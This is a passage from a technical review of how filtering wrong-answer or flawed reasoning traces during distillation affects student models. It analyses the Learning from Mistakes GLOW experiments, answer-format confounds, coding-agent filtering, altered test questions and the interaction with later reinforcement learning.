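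The ratio may not predict how useful the gpt-oss models' traces are in larger datasets. Their traces had some of the worst ratios, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.7% after training on those from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 47.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's. Li, Xi and colleagues, in the work on branching described earlier, found that the same student learned more from gpt-oss-120b than from R1, but they trained it on about 500,000 traces, a hundred times as many. Perhaps a student needs many examples to adjust to an unfamiliar style before it can benefit from the more direct reasoning.

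Yang and colleagues also checked the traces that the ratio selected for Qwen2.5-7B and found right answers in 81.2% of them, compared with 81.6% across all the teachers. With 33 candidates for each problem, a score that favoured right answers should have done much better. The selected traces were also only slightly longer than average. The ratio removed the gpt-oss traces, which were too unfamiliar, and most of the Nemotron-Super traces, which were too predictable, but it did not filter out wrong answers.

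When a problem had at least one right trace, the researchers tried discarding its wrong-answer traces before applying the ratio. This did not help, as average accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 51.3% without the extra step. Wrong-answer traces also had little effect in other mathematics experiments.

These figures cover only wrong final answers, so they don't measure how many step errors, loops or truncated traces a score removes. Misra and colleagues used a program to corrupt solutions, so it is known which traces were altered and how. A researcher could run each score over these solutions and count how many of the altered traces it catches.

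## Whether the gains hold on new subjects, altered questions and after reinforcement learning

Most experiments described so far tested students on the subject they had trained on, usually mathematics. A filter could raise scores in that subject but lower them in others. Its benefit could also disappear when developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, as many do.

In one experiment, student models trained on mathematics traces with right answers scored 10 to 15 points lower on general reasoning than those trained on traces with wrong answers. But most of the "wrong" answers were probably right, and much of the gap may come from how the models wrote their answers. Reinforcement learning has erased nearly all the damage from flawed fine-tuning traces on easy mathematics, but it may not on harder problems. There is almost no evidence on whether the gains hold when questions are altered.

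### Mathematics traces tested on other subjects

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning and sorted its traces by whether the final answer matched the answer key. They dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens and kept about 3,600 of each kind. They then trained five student models for 20 epochs on the right-answer traces, the wrong-answer traces or both.

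The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, three tests of general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard), and two tests on planning and medicine. Each cell gives results for right-answer traces, wrong-answer traces and both.

| Student | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) | Planning and medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 / 37.2 / 36.3 | 41.5 / 52.4 / 51.7 | 45.0 / 48.1 / 47.7 |
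| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 / 53.5 / 52.7 | 51.4 / 66.2 / 65.6 | 51.0 / 55.4 / 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 / 63.8 / 67.4 | 65.9 / 75.8 / 76.7 | 63.9 / 65.3 / 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 / 74.1 / 71.7 | 71.3 / 81.2 / 80.6 | 66.6 / 68.5 / 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 / 20.5 / 22.2 | 36.7 / 51.1 / 51.5 | 39.5 / 49.2 / 49.4 |

In mathematics, neither kind of trace was consistently better. On general reasoning, every student scored much higher after training on wrong-answer traces than on right-answer traces. Training on right-answer traces still raised scores above those of the original models (Qwen2.5-7B started at 44.5%).

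For a developer deciding whether to filter, the relevant comparison is between the right-answer traces alone and both sets together. On general reasoning, the combined set did about as well as the wrong-answer traces alone, so filtering lowered these student models' scores by 9 to 15 points. The combined set is twice as large as the right-answer set, but size can't be the main reason for the gap, because the wrong-answer set did about as well at half the size.

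### How many of the wrong answers were wrong

Tian and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro read every wrong-answer trace and assign it one of nine error types. The type "evaluation system" means the answer key was wrong or the checker misread a correct answer. Gemini chose it for 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces, or 71%. If those labels are right, the teacher made a mistake in only 1,061 of the traces.

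The researchers also ran the experiment with traces on MMLU questions, about 8,700 of each kind. Gemini attributed only 23% of these wrong-answer traces to faults in the evaluation system and found logical errors in 47%. The table compares the two experiments, averaged over the five students. A positive number means training on wrong-answer traces gave better results.

| Training questions | Traces blamed on the key or checker | Lead on the training subject (points) | Lead on other subjects (points) |
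|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning | 71% | −0.6 | +12.0 (general reasoning), +4.1 (planning and medicine) |
| MMLU | 23% | −2.4 | +2.0 (mathematics), +1.4 (planning and medicine) |

The set with far more real mistakes did more harm on its own subject and helped much less elsewhere. So the large benefit in the first experiment probably did not come from mistakes.

Two datasets can't establish this firmly, because they also differ in subject, size and question format. Gemini may also have accepted some persuasive but wrong traces. But even if it was wrong about half of the 2,599 it accepted, more than a third of the mathematics set would still have correct answers.

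The smaller lead in the MMLU experiment may be real. Much of it comes from the small AMC 2023 test, but the wrong-answer students still led in mathematics without that test, by 0.6 to 1.5 points for the Qwen models and 4.9 points for Llama. Training on real mistakes about general knowledge apparently did not harm performance in mathematics.

One printed trace contains useful reasoning despite its wrong answer. In the problem, a graph shows that Sam drove 160 miles in five hours, an average of 32 miles per hour. The trace correctly divides total distance by total time, but it counts each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20 and gets 64. It then checks the total by adding up the distances for each hour, using the same wrong scale.

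### The variety explanation and GLOW

Tian and colleagues argue instead that right-answer traces resemble each other, so the student fits them quickly and learns shortcuts that work only in mathematics. Wrong-answer traces, they say, go wrong in many ways, which slows the fitting and pushes the student towards reasoning that works more widely.

They support this with measurements of entropy, the spread of a student's next-token probabilities. When the students answered mathematics problems, entropy during their reasoning averaged 1.01 for the one trained on wrong-answer traces and 0.75 for the one trained on right-answer traces. The student trained on wrong-answer traces also used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often. In one problem that rules out *x* = 0, the student trained on right-answer traces answered 0 anyway, while the other tried 3, found that it failed, and then reached the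 correct answer, 5.

The rest of the data fits this explanation poorly. The MMLU set contains over six times as many real mistakes, yet it gave the smaller benefit. Qwen2.5-32B fitted the wrong-answer MMLU traces more slowly, as it should if the explanation is right, but did no better in mathematics (65.7% compared with 65.8%) and almost no better on planning and medicine.

The timing doesn't suggest overfitting either. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on mathematics traces with right answers, its scores on all three general tests kept rising between the 5th and 20th epochs. Its deficit on MMLU-Pro was already 21 points after five epochs and ended at 19. If growing reliance on mathematical shortcuts had caused the deficit, it should have widened with more training.

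The researchers built a training method on their explanation. GLOW, short for Gain-based Loss Weighting, keeps all the traces and gives more weight to those on which the student is making little progress. Let Δ be the fall in a trace's loss since the previous epoch. The trace's weight is then

$$w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23. Early in training, wrong-answer traces made up as much as 75% to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples, though they were half of the data.

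Compared with ordinary training on the same mixed mathematics traces, GLOW raised general reasoning by 0.4 to 2.0 points and mathematics by 1.4 to 3.1. For student models trained on the MMLU traces, it raised mathematics by 2.1 to 5.3 points. These gains are consistent across the five student models but much smaller than the gain from leaving the data unfiltered. The method also can't separate useful hard traces from those that are hard to learn because they are wrong.

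### Answer format, difficulty and length

The two sets of traces may differ in ways other than correctness. Tian and colleagues made the sets equal in size and limited the length of each trace, but they do not report matching the sets on questions, difficulty, average length or answer format. The wrong-answer set probably contains more hard questions, whose traces are likely to be longer and to change approach more often. These differences could also explain the higher entropy.

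Answer format could matter even more. A checker can easily parse a single number, so many traces in the right-answer set will end in one. It may misparse lists, sentences and unusual expressions, which puts traces ending in them in the wrong-answer set even if the answer is correct. A student model trained only on the right-answer set might then answer a multiple-choice question with a value instead of an option letter and be marked wrong.

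The size of the gap on each test partly supports this idea. The wrong-answer students led by 13 to 21 points on MMLU-Pro, which includes many calculations, compared with 2 to 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard. The idea would also explain why the mixed data did so well, since a minority of traces could be enough to keep the student flexible. If the idea is right, the gap should shrink when the training questions are all multiple-choice, as it did with MMLU. However, the lead was only 1 to 3 points for the Qwen students on the medical test, which is also multiple-choice.

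In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,607 mathematics traces by Qwen3-14B that had correct answers. The model then scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing should give about 10% because most questions have ten options. The same model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. These scores are hard to explain without a format problem.

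This affects their wider comparison too. Across twelve tests outside mathematics, the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 43.8% and the one trained on Qwen3-14B's traces averaged 34.9%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of that gap. On the other ten tests, the gap is only 3 points.

Two simple checks could show how much of the effect in Tian and colleagues' experiment comes from format. One is to count the multiple-choice responses that contain no readable option. The other is to train one student model on the traces that Gemini classified as failures of the evaluation system, and another on an equal number of traces with real mistakes.

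### Adding wrong answers to a larger dataset

Hou and colleagues also tested the effect of adding wrong-answer traces to right-answer ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote eight answers to each question, then used the resulting model as a teacher for the original. The first dataset had 39,623 right-answer traces, the same as the number of correct answers the model gave during reinforcement learning. The second added 98,641 wrong-answer traces.

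The student trained on the larger set averaged 43.7% on the twelve tests outside mathematics, about the same as reinforcement learning and slightly better than the student trained on the right-answer traces alone. The larger set therefore did no visible harm, even though 71% of its traces were marked wrong. But it had about 3.5 times as many traces as the right-answer set, so the student may have benefited from having more examples, whether or not the answers were right. Wrong-answer traces do have the advantage that the developer has already generated them.

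Training for three epochs on the smaller dataset took nearly as much computation as training once on the larger one, but gave lower scores on general reasoning. In mathematics, however, Kopiczko and colleagues found that a small set repeated many times beat a large set used once. The best balance between repetition and new traces may therefore depend on whether the developer wants better performance on the training subject or on others.

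The choice of teacher mattered more than any of this. When Qwen3-14B wrote the traces, with the same numbers of right and wrong ones, the student averaged 36.7% on the twelve tests, 7 points lower.

Training on more traces could help on other subjects partly because larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods. A language model sorted the methods in the traces into 138 kinds, such as parity arguments and generating functions. When Hou and colleagues trained a student without traces that used rare methods, it used such methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 108 for a student trained on the usual traces. An answer filter could have a similar effect if the teacher fails more often when it uses rare methods. However, the experiment counted how often the student used each method, so it doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the rare ones.

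Filtering by question did help in one case. Hou and colleagues dropped the questions that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning, which left about 10,000 traces. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and general reasoning improved. They suggest that training a student model to imitate solutions far beyond its ability harms its other skills.

### Evidence that quality still matters

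*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that low-quality data hurts performance on other subjects. It also reports that long reasoning traces can improve performance on many subjects, even when the traces come from Countdown, the number puzzle where wrong-answer traces did the most harm in Chandra and colleagues' experiments. Stronger student models learned procedures that carried over to other tasks, while weaker ones copied the long-winded style.

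Performance on other subjects can also dip early in training and recover later. A developer who tests two students after a fixed number of steps might catch one during the dip and the other after it, and wrongly credit the filter with the difference. This is less of a concern for Tian and colleagues, who trained for 20 epochs and tested at several points, than for Hou and colleagues, who mostly trained for one epoch.

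Filtering has also helped coding agents across several tests. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a program that ranks an agent's attempts to fix software without setting up and running each project. From 16,000 attempts, the experiment compared the 4,000 highest-ranked with a random 4,000, making it one of the few with a matched control.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
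|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,000 attempts | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Highest-ranked 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |

The model trained on all the attempts did no better than the original on any of the three tests. Filtering beat random selection by 2.4 points on Verified and by slightly more on the other two, which cover more programming languages and harder tasks. All three test coding, so they can't show whether filtering coding attempts would help or harm a model's mathematics or general knowledge.

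### Altered questions

A student can do well on a familiar test and still fail when the questions change slightly. Researchers can check for this by altering questions in ways that should not make them harder. The pens problem could change like this:

| Alteration | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Mira has four boxes of a dozen pens and hands out 15. How many remain? | 33 |
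| New numbers | Packs of 14, of which Mira buys 6 and gives away 27 pens | 57 |
| Irrelevant information | The original, plus "Each pack costs 3 euros" | 33 |
| Misleading information | The original, plus "Her brother thinks she has 43 left" | 33 |

None of the filtering experiments described so far compares students on such questions, so it is unknown whether removing wrong answers, step errors or overthinking makes a student more robust to those questions.

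A higher score on altered questions would not be enough to show that filtering makes a student model more robust. Suppose a student trained on filtered data scores 80% on the original questions and 74% on the altered ones, while a student trained on a random selection scores 77% and 72%. The filter has made the first student better at mathematics but not more robust, because that student loses 6 points when the questions change and the second loses 5.

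The closest evidence is indirect. Yu and colleagues found that a student trained on wrong answers could often solve the questions it had trained on, so it had not just memorised the answers. Changing the numbers in those questions would test whether it had learned a general method. Hou and colleagues used MMLU-Pro+, a variant of MMLU-Pro designed to detect shortcuts, but some of their students scored about 1% on both versions, which is too low to tell whether they were robust.

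The effect might also depend on the filter. Removing traces that state the answer early could make a student model less likely to follow a misleading hint, because it would train on fewer examples of arguing towards an answer already given. Cutting out repeated checks could make the model more likely to miss a trap in the question. Both are guesses. A few hundred altered questions could begin to test them, but detecting a difference of 1 or 2 points would take thousands.

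### When reinforcement learning follows

SFT trains a student to copy wrong traces, while reinforcement learning with a correct answer key penalises the student for writing them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides the reinforcement learning signal into a part that reinforces right answers and a part that penalises wrong ones. The penalty can undo bad habits that the student learned from flawed SFT data.

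For this to happen, the student has to succeed sometimes. GRPO learns from a question only when the group of answers includes both right and wrong ones. With sixteen answers per question and a success rate of *p* on each, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 98% at a success rate of 22%, 15% at 1%, and less than 2% at 0.1%. SFT data that raises a student's success rate on hard problems from 0.1% to 1% would therefore give reinforcement learning about nine times as many questions to learn from. On easy problems, the quality of the SFT data makes little difference to the number of usable questions.

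This may be why errors in the SFT data hardly mattered after reinforcement learning in Misra and colleagues' experiments, where the model could already solve 22% of the test questions in one attempt. Hou and colleagues cite two other studies that are consistent with this. One found that reinforcement learning can restore abilities that a model lost on other subjects during SFT. The other found that a high score after SFT may be a poor predictor of the score after reinforcement learning.

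Tian and colleagues found that a difference between ordinary SFT and GLOW lasted through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed traces with each method, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

| Test | SFT (%) | GLOW (%) | SFT, then reinforcement learning (%) | GLOW, then reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.6 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 80.2 |
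| MMLU | 72.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.7 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 57.4 |

GLOW's lead shrank from 3 points to 2 on MATH-500 but grew from about 2 points to between 3 and 4 on the two general tests. So the way a model is trained during SFT can still matter after reinforcement learning, perhaps most on subjects that the reinforcement learning doesn't cover. But this is a single comparison with one model. Both students trained on the same unfiltered traces, so it tests a way of weighting traces and doesn't directly test removing them.

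The researchers also suggest that students trained on wrong-answer traces would make good starting points for reinforcement learning. On subjects outside their training data, these students solved more questions when allowed 4 to 32 attempts, which should produce more mixed groups. Testing this would only require running the same reinforcement learning on the students already trained on right answers, wrong answers and both.

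Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to fix every kind of flaw. It discourages wrong answers and responses that never finish, because neither earns a reward. But a right answer is still rewarded when it comes from bad reasoning or is followed by pages of needless checking, unless the reward also depends on the reasoning or the length. Filtering out traces with those flaws may therefore keep more of its benefit after reinforcement learning than filtering out wrong answers does.

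### Flawed traces and flawed rewards

Reinforcement learning can correct what SFT taught only if its own rewards are right. Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys had no later training stage to repair the damage. For a developer who plans to use both methods, correcting the keys for reinforcement learning is probably a better use of a limited budget than removing every flawed SFT trace.

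Gemini classified 2,599 traces as cases of a wrong answer key or a misread answer. Dropping them from the SFT data would remove some sound examples and perhaps some variety in answer format. Reusing their questions for reinforcement learning with the same keys and checker could train the student away from right answers.
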